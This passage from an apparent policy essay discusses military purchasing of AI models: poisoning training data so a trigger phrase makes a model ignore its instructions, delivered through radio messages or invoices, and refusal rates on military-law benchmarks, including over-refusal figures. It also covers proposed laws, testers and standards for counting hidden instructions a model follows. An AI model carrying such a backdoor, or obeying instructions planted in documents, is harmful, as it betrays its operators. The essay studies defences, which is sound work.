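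Setting safety rules through military contracts also leaves the buyer to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the buyer may accept a risk that falls mostly on others. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that AI companies are taking over that decision. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that image recognition developed for Maven correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions, compared with 84% for soldiers. A commander might still prefer the software because it can search far more pictures, but a family living near a tractor that it mistakes for a tank has no say in that choice.

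### Tampering: a shared interest

Military and civilian interests overlap most clearly in resistance to tampering. An attacker could poison a model's training data so that a certain phrase makes the model ignore its instructions. An enemy could then put the phrase in a radio message that an army's model summarises, or a thief could put it in an invoice that a bank's model reads. If the army and the bank use the same weights, a single repair protects them both. The army may also pay for a more thorough search for such tampering than the bank would, because it expects foreign intelligence services to attack it.

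Sharing weights between commercial and military models also creates a risk. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that attackers can reach military systems through weaknesses in commercial models, since developers don't keep the two separate. Toh and Ayoub want a commission to study whether models built only for the military would reduce that risk. Such models might make the Pentagon's systems more secure, but civilian users such as banks would no longer benefit from the military's search for flaws.

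The interest that military and civilian users share has limits, even when they use the same model. An intelligence agency that discovered the phrase might keep it secret if a foreign army also used the model. A contract could prevent this by requiring the government to report any fault it finds to the developer. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as tampering. Civilians may see retraining a model to refuse a dangerous request as a repair, but the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's power to make such changes as a supply chain risk.

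### Refusals: a possible conflict

FitzGerald and colleagues write that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate question. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2% of the veterans' questions, which were chosen as likely to cause refusals. Refusals were much rarer in another test. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and no model refused more than 1.7% of them.

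The difference comes largely from the questions. Johns and colleagues asked what the rules require and removed violent wording, so their test probably understates how often models refuse in the field. The test also shows that wrong answers can be a bigger problem than refusals. Qwen 3 Next, the model that refused most often, gave a wrong answer about nine times as often as it refused. An officer who relied on a wrong answer about detainees could break the law, but after a refusal the officer would at least turn to the rulebook. Johns and colleagues still take refusals seriously because models tend to refuse questions on high-stakes subjects, such as when troops may open fire.

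For many requests, the army and the public want the same response.

| Request | From a soldier | From an unknown member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Explain when troops may fire in self-defence | Answer | Answer |
| Explain in detail how a captured roadside bomb works | Answer, if the soldier disposes of bombs | Refuse |
| Plan an attack meant to kill civilians | Refuse | Refuse |

The conflict is in the middle row. Suppose 100,000 members of the public ask about the bomb and 20 of them want to build one. Refusing frustrates 99,980 harmless people, but answering could help 20 dangerous ones. The same proportion among 1,000 bomb-disposal engineers would be 0.2 dangerous people, and vetting should lower that further. The engineers may also die without the answer. It is sensible to refuse the public and to answer the engineers, so the developer needs either a reliable way to know who is asking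 or a separate military version.

A purchasing rule can easily reward the wrong behavior. Johns and colleagues suggest that buyers screen models with their test, which counts every refusal as a failure. This scoring is fair because all the questions have a lawful answer, but used alone, the test would reward a model that never refuses. Johns and colleagues also call for "calibrated refusals" that separate lawful requests from prohibited ones, which a buyer could test with requests from the table's last row.

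The Pentagon has an interest in what the country's enemies can learn from a public chatbot, as the NSA's role in testing models' hacking skills shows. But a contract clause about the military version doesn't serve that interest. The purchasing office benefits when the model answers more of its staff's questions, and it has no obvious reason to spend its budget on refusals that protect civilians.

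### Statutes, outside testers and common standards

Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle questions that are now settled in contracts. A statute would be public, and a president couldn't repeal it alone. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* proposes limits in the next defence bill, and a Senate panel had approved some by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Most of these proposals, like the Banks-Gillibrand bill on reporting by large AI contractors, concern the military and its suppliers, so protecting people who use ordinary chatbots would require a general law.

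The courts are a less promising remedy. They ruled on Anthropic's exclusion because the company had a clear grievance and the money to sue. Toh and Ayoub note that courts almost never examine how the government conducts a war or secret surveillance, so a statute on those subjects would also need to require reports to Congress and give inspectors access to the systems.

Independent testers would help make up for the Pentagon's lack of expertise. Goussac and Boulanin think a military can either train its own testers or rely on trusted outsiders, but can't simply accept a supplier's assurances. CSIS wants Britain to do both, by becoming a better-informed customer and growing a market of firms that check AI. A tester that published its results could help hospitals and banks as well as armies. But it can't stop anyone from buying or selling a model that fails, so its findings matter most when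 a law or contract requires models to pass.

Common public standards could connect these approaches. A standards body might publish a method for hiding instructions in documents and counting how many a model follows. An army could then require that the model follow fewer than one in 10,000, while a library might accept one in 100. The developer would run the same kind of test for both, and neither customer would have to design it. For refusals, the standard could list requests that every version must refuse and leave cases like the bomb-disposal engineer's to each contract. This would fit Khlaaf and Myers West's point that safety depends on the use, though voters and legislators would still need a say in the limits that protect the public.

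Allenhöfer likewise concedes that purchasing alone cannot set durable, uniform standards. She sees it as an interim measure that can later supply the practical detail general laws lack. Buyers could cite a draft standard before Congress acts, but they could also ignore it. Agencies had much the same freedom over software accessibility until Congress rewrote Section 508.
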